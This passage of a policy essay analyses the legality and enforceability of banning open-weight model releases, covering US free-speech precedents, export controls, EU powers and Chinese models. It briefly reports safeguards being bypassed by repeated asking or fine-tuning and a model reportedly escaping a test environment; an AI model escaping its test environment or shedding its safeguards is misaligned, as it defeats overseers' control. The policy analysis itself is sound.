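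There is little direct evidence that regulatory uncertainty deters releases, but some people see such uncertainty as a policy tool. Weber and Renbarger report that OpenAI's Dean Ball expected the government to leave Chinese models legal but use vague agency guidance to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on anyone who used them. David Sacks called this use of uncertainty "completely unacceptable". Ball was discussing the use of models, but unclear rules on publication could deter developers in the same way.

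A legislator could reduce developers' uncertainty by letting them submit a model for testing before release and giving them a binding answer by a fixed date. If the model passed, the developer would face no punishment later for a danger the test had missed, so the public would bear the risk of any mistake. If the regulator had too few testers, the queue would delay every release near the threshold.

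### Benefits that can wait

If the law eventually allowed publication, some of the benefits would only be delayed. Historians of AI could study the effects of the model's training years afterwards, teachers could use the model in class, and researchers could repeat old experiments. A clinic that needs an offline model for a rare language would also benefit, although its patients would have gone without it in the meantime.

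The commercial value falls faster. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models typically caught up with a new closed model within about 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. An open model that is released a year late may have to compete with closed models several generations ahead.

Suppose an open model's advantage over the best legal alternative is worth $10 million in its first month and shrinks by 10 percent each month. Its lifetime value would be $100 million, and a one-year delay would lose about 72 percent of that. If the value shrank by only 2 percent a month, as it might for a model that serves a neglected language, the same delay would lose about 22 percent of the total. These rates are invented, but they show why the same waiting period would lose some users much more of a model's value than others.

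Other losses would be permanent. A security team could not use weights released later to stop an attack that had already happened, and a later release would not create a startup that never opened. Outside researchers might also find a flaw only after millions of people had used the closed version. Vetted researchers and incident responders should therefore have access from the first day of any waiting period before public release.

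## Would a ban be lawful, and could it be enforced?

If the United States banned a company from publishing a model's weights, the company would probably sue. Its best argument would be that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of speech, though no court has yet ruled on whether weights count as speech. European regulators have clearer powers. In both places, a government can stop a known developer before publication far more easily than it can track down copies afterwards.

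### Prior restraint and the encryption case

A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from publishing, rather than a penalty for having published. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI rules might fare in court, Mark and Scher (2025) take the case to mean that the government can block publication only if it is sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A licensing scheme is a milder restraint because an official may approve publication.

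The closest precedent for open weights concerns encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The State Department refused to license either the program or the paper describing it, and he sued. A district court held that code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed about source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They expressly left open whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is also speech.

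The panel's opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says that the State Department settled with Bernstein. According to the news outlet SAN, regulators loosened the rules and the case ended on a technicality a few years later. Either way, no appeals court gave a final ruling. Other courts have often cited the withdrawn opinion, but it was narrower than the popular slogan "code is speech."

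### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights have little in common with the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program. A programmer can read source code to learn how a program works, but even an expert learns nothing from reading billions of numbers. Weights mainly control what a machine does, which makes them more like object code. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that this doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein allows that publishing weights could be speech in rare cases, such as when someone does it to protest regulation.

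Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He regards a language model's weights as data rather than instructions, and says the data represent a huge collection of human speech that the developer selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court indicated that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the compiling. Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read the weights, since they cannot read the marks on a CD either. He adds that a model can have a point of view. For example, one trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. The free-speech group FIRE makes a related claim about chatbots in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*,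 which describes a developer's choices in training data and fine-tuning as protected expression.

The CD comparison is weaker than it looks, because a CD player plays back a recording, while a model writes sentences that nobody put into it. Paradis accepts that models are more abstract than recordings but finds nothing in existing law that makes the difference matter. His argument about viewpoint is better. It would count heavily against a law that singled out models for their opinions, but a capability threshold would treat the Fox model and the MSNBC model alike.

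A ban might survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights are speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, argues that a safety law restricts weights because of what they do, regardless of what they express. Courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of that kind, even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

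Rozenshtein also observes that people rarely need a model's weights to use it, since hundreds of millions of people already use closed models. That is true as long as closed models stay available. If a government banned open release and then also cut off access to a closed model, its citizens would have a much stronger constitutional claim.

### What a licensing law would need

Mark and Scher expect a court to treat a scheme of approval before release as an "administrative prior restraint". Courts accept such restraints if the law contains four safeguards: clear standards for granting or refusing permission, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. A scheme that is neutral about content and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech does not need these safeguards. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*,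 Vagle (2026) thinks any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. This seems wise, since the protections would also make the system harder for officials to abuse.

Because the regulator would have to justify refusing a release, it would have to prove that fine-tuning can remove the model's safety training. A legislature could not simply shift that burden to the developer.

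A court would apply strict scrutiny if the law restricted speech because of its content, and the government would have to show that the law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Otherwise, the court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the law be substantially related to an important interest. Courts have counted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests. Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to contain both content-based and content-neutral rules, partly because testers judge a language model by the text it produces.

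A low threshold would be hard to defend as narrow, because it would cover many small models that pose no threat. According to the Lawfare article, a law like California's SB 1047 could also fail if regulators rejected every application without reading it or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. By the article's reasoning, an honest test would be lawful even if every current model failed it, just as a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year is lawful even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies.

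A ban that ends once developers can build safeguards that users can't remove would be an awkward case under this reasoning. Legislators would pass it knowing that no existing safeguard could meet the standard, and opponents would call the test a pretence. The government could answer them more convincingly if it published the pass mark and funded research on meeting it.

Congress would also have to pass the law itself. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher doubt that existing statutes give any agency enough power to license models. They consider slow rulemaking the largest obstacle to licensing, and the First Amendment a smaller one.

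### Collective control as a legal reason

Courts are likely to be more receptive to a ban when the harm is concrete. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on technology for making sexualised images of people, because the balance of harms strongly favoured the state. The judge could easily see whom the law protected, though refusing to suspend a law is a smaller step than upholding it.

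Biological weapons are also a definite threat for a court to consider. Mark and Scher draw a comparison with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without having to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher warn that the risk of losing control of AI may be too abstract for some judges. Gradual disempowerment is even more abstract, since it involves no designated enemy and no attack.

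Two other cases they cite, on different points, suggest how a court might respond to a political argument for a ban. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court protected corporate spending on political speech and said that the appearance of influence or access would not make voters lose faith in democracy. A judge who takes that view may not be persuaded that obedient software shifts influence away from the public. *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) is more favorable to a ban. The Court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for donations. The state's interest was public confidence in its judges, so the health of an institution can be a compelling interest even though nobody can measure it precisely. But a ban on publishing weights would reach much further than Florida's rule, which restricted one kind of request by a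 few candidates.

The protective disposition itself might cause trouble. Testing whether a model defends elected officials against its own user comes closer to testing which side it takes, while a test for help with pathogens measures what it can do. Mark and Scher distinguish safety tests from censorship, such as the refusal of DeepSeek's R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, and a government-written disposition could fall into either category.

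Developers could also object that the government was compelling their speech. Groups that supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon told a court that requiring Claude to express ideas the company rejects is "classic compelled speech", according to SAN. Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on a different claim, finding that it would probably succeed in showing that the government had retaliated against it. A legislature could reduce the risk of a compelled-speech challenge by defining the disposition in terms of a model's actions, such as not bypassing a legally required approval, rather than its opinions about government.

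### Export controls and published material

Export-control law might seem to allow a ban without new legislation from Congress, because it already lets the Commerce Department require export licences at short notice. It covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Weights posted on a public website would be immediately available to foreigners.

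The obstacle to using export controls is their exemption for published material. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the export regulations do not cover software already widely disseminated, and a similar provision in sanctions law, the Berman Amendment, protects "informational materials". Both provisions reflect First Amendment values. Commerce still controls some published encryption software and certain files for printing guns. It could perhaps write another exception for model weights, but a developer would then argue that the exception violates the First Amendment, a question the exemption now avoids.

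The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not cover open ones. A company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights, which is what a ban would have to prevent. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule that rescinded it regulates computing power, requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that sell large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

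### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

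David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found a narrow weakness that exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review points out that customers who query a model never see its weights, and that the regulations do not count potential access to a technology as a release of it. Commerce might reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on foreign nationals inside the United States exclude object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

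Legion, a Californian legal-software company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over its export controls on Anthropic's models. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's founder feared the government could impose the same controls on OpenAI or anyone else. SAN reports that the suit argued from the limits of export-control law and made no First Amendment argument. The court may now have nothing to decide, because a week after the suit was filed the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

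The episode shows that a government can stop a known American developer in an afternoon, without a hearing or a public rule, but it is weak evidence that the government could lawfully prevent publication. Publication would be easier to restrict in one respect, because Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both regard weights as the technology itself, so giving them to a foreign national is probably an export. But material that anyone may download falls under the exemption, and no court has said whether Commerce could step in just before a company posts it. The order also worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights. Fable had been on sale for three days, and if Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, it could have complied fully with the order and everyone else would still have had the model.

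The way the affair ended is a bad sign for collective control. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. No published standard defined that term. An official with this power could as easily demand that a company remove a protective disposition as add one. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the directive amounted to mandatory licensing of frontier models, which an executive order had ruled out about two weeks earlier. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure.

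### European powers

In the European Union, the Commission can already require developers to withdraw some models from the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, whether or not their weights are open. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

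These powers apply to one model at a time, after the Commission has looked at the evidence. Nobody needs the Commission's permission to publish a model, so the Act falls well short of a ban above a threshold. But developers can be required to notify the Commission months before release, so an alert regulator would have time to raise concerns while the weights were still private.

The Act's definition of systemic risk suits a political argument better than the American bills do. It includes serious negative effects on fundamental rights or on "society as a whole", whereas SB 1047 required mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. The Commission would still have to link the harm to the model's advanced capabilities, which would be hard for a slow loss of influence because it has many causes. European courts would also weigh free expression, but they would mostly ask whether the restriction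 was proportionate, without starting from the American presumption against prior restraints.

Withdrawing a model does little once other people have copies. The European Commission could make a developer take down its official download page. But someone who had already stripped the model's safety training and reposted it would usually have no obligations under the EU AI Act's rules for model developers, because the fine-tuning used too little computing power for those rules to apply.

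### Stopping a developer before publication

A ban is easiest to enforce while one company holds the only copies of a model. Few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and regulators know who most of them are. A licensing law could require notice when training starts and forbid release until the regulator had answered. If a company seemed about to release the model before then, a court could order it to wait.

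Fines alone would not be enough, because a company that expected large gains might publish and pay, and a start-up close to bankruptcy would have little to lose. Since nobody can reverse publication, the law would need to prevent it, perhaps with personal penalties for executives who ignored an order not to publish.

Leaks are harder to prevent than official releases. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Mark and Scher compare model developers to builders of nuclear reactors, who must install features that prevent accidents. They suggest requiring developers to use isolated computers and protect their models against theft. These measures would help prevent leaks even if Congress never banned open release.

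A model's weights are easier to keep secret than ideas. In 1979 a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same material. Outsiders could piece together the bomb's basic design from public sources, but they cannot work out a model's trillions of weights that way. They would have to steal the file or train a model of their own.

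### Chasing copies afterwards

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at "the right chokepoints". MacCarthy's proposed ban would rely on two chokepoints, hosting sites and cloud companies. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun control. He thinks outlawed models would go underground and be as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards.

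At a common level of compression, half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three hours. Peng's "minutes" is therefore too short for the largest models, but few courts could act within three hours. Running the model is harder than copying it, because a user would need at least ten Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, just to store the weights. A hobbyist or a small terrorist cell would probably have to rent that equipment, and a cloud company might notice. A university, a large company or an intelligence service could buy it.

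MacCarthy is right that the law can reach many users, but it misses the best equipped. It would also reach fewer users as chips improved and people distilled the outlawed model into smaller ones. He acknowledges that companies and data centres abroad are a more serious problem for enforcement.

Hosting sites would have a harder job than he suggests. A digital fingerprint would identify only exact copies of a banned file, so to catch altered models a site would have to look for close matches to the original or rely on people to report them. A law that punished every missed copy would push sites to delete lawful models too, so it would be fairer to penalise a host only if it knew it was hosting a banned model and failed to act.

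Whether the remaining copies matter depends on the kind of danger. Peng's objection is close to decisive for pathogens, because a single surviving copy may be enough to cause the harm.

MacCarthy's argument is much stronger for gradual disempowerment, which would come mostly from ordinary users. A bank or a tax office wants a supplier it can sue, regular updates and staff who can say openly which software they use. In the earlier example of 1,000 public offices, 50,000 improper orders succeeded in a year if 500 offices switched to a model without its safety training. If outlawing that model cut the number of offices using it to 25, the number of successful improper orders would fall to 12,000, even though anyone who really wanted the model could still get it.

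To have that effect, the law would have to forbid organisations from running the model as well as developers from publishing it. If a lawfully released model later failed a review, companies that had built products on it would need time to replace it. A ban on use would also be more open to legal challenge than a ban on release, because, as Rozenshtein accepts, people may have a First Amendment right to use models even if they have none to distribute weights.

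The government itself may be the one determined to misuse a model. A minister who wants an obedient model does not need Hugging Face or a commercial cloud, because the state has its own data centres and can order its staff to fine-tune a copy. The officials who enforce the ban may report to the same minister. A ban would therefore do more to prevent careless misuse in ordinary offices than to stop a deliberate plan by ministers. It would be more likely to stop such a plan if auditors who answer to the legislature could inspect government computers, and if opposition parties or private citizens could sue a ministry for running a forbidden model.

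## Would releases from other countries defeat a ban?

An American ban would stop companies in the United States from publishing weights, but most of the strongest open models now come from China. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a newsletter analysis, says Chinese labs supply practically all up-to-date open language models. The effect of a ban in one country would depend on how soon someone in another country published an equally capable model, and on whether people in the country with the ban could then use it.

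### Who publishes the strongest open models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day, according to The Wire China, it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that visitors see). No Chinese model had led it before. The leaderboard covers only one skill, so it is weak evidence of the model's other abilities.

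Several Chinese models have followed. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent released Hy4 in November and that Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, but the company announced its latest flagship model without releasing the weights.

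American companies still publish some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Reflection's Beam.

### How far behind the closed models they are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

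The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The lag can still be four months because it is measured from the first closed model, from any company, that reached the open model's level. An official choosing between models today would care more about the difference in quality than about the number of months.

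The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking only. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, came out shortly before Kimi K3's weights were due. The models were given 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others suited to a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

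AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they lack the active defenders that a real one has. It puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

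Other estimates fall in a similar range. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from six months earlier, and similar in hacking to one from four months earlier. For GLM-5.3, CAISI estimated a lag of about four months in hacking, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven, so the choice of tests can change the estimate by half. The true lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the companies hosting Chinese models for private tests may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

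A lag of four to eight months seems a reasonable working estimate for late 2026. Nobody appears to have measured the lag for the administrative work that matters to collective control, and AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

### What a one-country ban buys

The delay from a ban starts on the day a domestic developer would otherwise have published a model, so it can be shorter than the lag between the best closed model and an equal foreign open one. If an American company would have released a model two months behind the frontier, and an equal Chinese model would have appeared four months behind it, a ban delays open access by two months. It causes no delay for models that American companies would have kept closed anyway, which include most of their best.

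When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Chinese developers had already published models with similar general ability. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 142.2 for DeepSeek's updated R1, published in May, and 145.8 for a Qwen model that Alibaba published in July. The margins of error overlap. An American ban that summer would probably not have delayed the open release of models with this level of general ability, although OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss did slightly better than Chinese models on some biology tests.

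A ban would do more if an American company were about to publish a model better than every existing open one. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is an 80% chance an equal foreign model follows after 4 months and a 20% chance one follows after 12. The ban would then delay open access to a model that capable by an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 months, although the most likely delay would be only 4 months.

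A ban causes no delay if an equally capable model is already public. A legislator who thinks there is a 70 percent chance of this at the time of a typical release should expect an average delay of only about 1.7 months per model.

The delay would be longer if foreign developers learned from American releases. If withholding the weights lengthened both waits by half, to 6 and 18 months, the expected delay would rise to 8.4 months. This probably matters less than it once did, because American companies now do much of the borrowing, by building on Chinese models.

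### What anyone could do in that time

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A software company can do a lot in five months, but a ministry takes longer to prepare. In that time a government could list the decisions it has delegated to AI, write a procurement rule against altered models, and test what a model does after fine-tuning for obedience. It could not train a corps of auditors or set up an independent certifying body. Every closed release already gives governments some months' warning without a ban.

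On the invented figures, a ban that applied to each new generation would keep openly available models 5.6 months older than they would otherwise be. That delay might discourage some offices from switching to an obedient model, but only while the difference in quality matters for their work. A model that can handle a ministry's paperwork now can still handle it six months later, so once any developer anywhere has published one, withholding later models does little to discourage that ministry from switching.

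Foreign releases therefore come close to defeating a ban on publication alone. They weaken a ban less if it also forbids organisations from running the models, because that rule can cover Chinese weights as well as American ones. Someone planning a biological attack would ignore that rule, so against pathogens a one-country ban can do little more than delay access to such models.

### The objection that everyone would move to Chinese models

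If the United States stopped releasing open models, other countries would still need models to build on, and many have already chosen Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples from Asia. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme, was built on DeepSeek V3, as people discovered by reading its configuration files. The same programme paid for a model that the laboratory Abeja built on Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen.

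DeepSeek's low prices also make its models attractive. According to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro this autumn, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. AISI found a much larger difference on its simulated network, where a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Opus got further.

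The objection is stronger for people outside the United States. A Japanese ministry that adapts a Chinese model starts with the dispositions its Chinese developer chose. It can change them by fine-tuning, but many offices will keep the defaults, and the default safeguards may be weak. AISI's testers easily got past the safeguards in either Chinese model, and when V4-Pro refused a task, asking a few more times was enough to get it to comply. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Fine-tuning can remove an American open model's safety training too, so the difference hardly matters to a determined user, but it could matter to well-meaning officials who never alter the model.

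A ban would also conflict with the American aim of countering China with open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country needed more of them, according to América TeVé's *Estrategia global de seguridad de IA depende de cooperación EEUU-China*. A high threshold would reduce this conflict, because most models that foreign ministries can afford to run would remain legal, but it would leave the most capable open models to China.

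### Limits on chips, distillation and market access

Supporters of restrictions have several replies, two of which involve making foreign models worse or delaying them. In its July statement, Anthropic argued that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips, because it makes few advanced chips itself. The Commerce Department's November rules on remote computing partly cut off the supply and, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, also crack down on smuggling. The United States still licenses some chip sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200.

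China's developers have less computing power, but this has not kept them far behind. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold in China's own draft controls. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and came within two points of GPT-5, which had appeared almost six months earlier and used more than ten times as many, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Chip limits may well keep Chinese developers from overtaking the frontier, but open models that trail the frontier are enough to defeat a ban.

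Anthropic attributes part of this success to distillation, which it says can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. If so, stopping large-scale distillation would do more for a ban than chip limits would. If the two measures together made the quicker foreign follower take 8 months instead of 4, the expected delay in the earlier example would rise from 5.6 to 8.8 months. Both the extent of distillation and its contribution to catching up are disputed. Washington has accused Beijing of "aggressive and malicious" attempts to extract American capabilities, and Beijing has accused Washington of trying to build a monopoly.

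Chip limits may also have made Chinese developers more willing to release their models openly. Homeland Security News Wire argues that open release has worked well for China under American restrictions, because it spreads Chinese models abroad without an export licence. A company that cannot get enough chips to serve foreign customers loses less by letting them run the model themselves.

Of these measures, only market access directly affects the decision to publish. The United States could let Chinese companies sell hosted services to Americans on condition that they did not publish the weights of models above the threshold. The offer might appeal to companies that want revenue from abroad, and The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* reports that Beijing and the largest Chinese companies prefer to sell access while keeping the technology at home.

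Current American policy wastes this leverage. The October order that removed DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies applies regardless of what the company publishes. A developer that the United States excludes for being Chinese gains nothing in the American market by withholding dangerous weights.

### Will Beijing keep its models open?

The value of an American ban depends heavily on what the Chinese government allows, and the government has sent mixed signals. On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the pace of AI's progress. The Wire China concluded that open models had suited both the industry and Beijing so far, but that limits might now be necessary. The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based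 organisation for AI cooperation, through which China can offer its models abroad.

China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report analysed in the newsletter Transpacifica. Transpacifica argued that China already had the power to restrict open releases, so officials had evidently not been worried enough to use it. It suggested watching for companies that stopped publishing their best models, and for open models with limits required by the government.

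Both signs have since appeared weakly. Alibaba kept its latest flagship closed, but it had done the same with its top model earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models. The reductions followed the draft export rules of 16 October, which would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure and require licences for the strongest models. It is unclear whether the companies acted on instructions or anticipated the rules.

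The Standard cites a source familiar with the discussions who expects the draft to become law by the end of the year, with guidelines to follow. A person briefed on the companies' questions said that, in the worst case, developers might have to keep separate domestic and foreign versions of the same downloadable model. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the proposal shows that Beijing could shut off the supply, not that it has decided to.

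A more direct sign of restraint is that Z.AI, one of China's leading open developers, has accepted in writing that it should not publish some models. It co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, under which a developer suspends the release of a model that crosses a red line. But the framework is voluntary, and no model is yet known to have crossed a red line, so nobody has seen whether Z.AI would hold one back.

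If there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing stops releases at the level in question, and developers in another country would then need 24 months to match the American model, the expected delay rises from 5.6 to about 11 months. An American ban would therefore do the most good if China were also restricting its models, for whatever reason.

China's draft export controls mostly protect Chinese technology and state security. This matters for collective control because a government that can open and close the supply of models gains influence over everyone who relies on them. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that Indian businesses already face uncertainty about future releases. If the United States and China both closed their best models, an Indian ministry would have to rent one from a company answerable to the US or Chinese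 government.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to set up talks on AI. American media reported, without official confirmation, that the summit's agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by terrorists and other non-state groups. Open models have been much less visible in the talks since then.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the results: regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and another round in November. The bulletin does not mention open weights.

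Before that round, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state media, named three likely topics: agreeing on how to define and grade serious risks, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing more countries into the discussion. Its main example of an incident was a model escaping control. Bessent added a more relevant topic on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

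When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also reached an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. At the regional summit that week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

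The incident channel is the most concrete result of the U.S.-China talks so far, but it too is unfinished. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A warning after release also comes too late for open weights. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the columnist Gilad Abiri makes a similar point about powerful systems in general and proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing one.

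The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither seems to have announced results by early December. The dialogue has produced no publicly known commitment about open weights, though an exchange on testing could lead to one.

### What a treaty would have to verify

The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open models are an unusually promising subject for an agreement between the United States and China. Anyone can download a published model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither country has to trust the other's inspectors. Both countries also want open models to flourish, and a disaster involving one model could turn the public in both against all of them.

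Recent events support the claim of a shared interest. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI test environment, though it did not go on to attack other companies' websites. Anthropic is generally hostile to China's government, but it also thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China too.

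A treaty has to keep dangerous models from being published, so they must be checked while only the developer has the weights. At that stage, an open developer's model is as hard to check as a closed developer's. The argument that open models are easier to verify applies only after publication.

Neither China nor the United States yet has the domestic inspectors that a treaty could rely on. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms of services offered to the public, and can require security assessments before launch. No rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access while a model is in training. China's newest safety framework recommends that developers check safety during training and mentions models that deceive their evaluators, but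 it is only guidance. In the United States, testing before release is voluntary.

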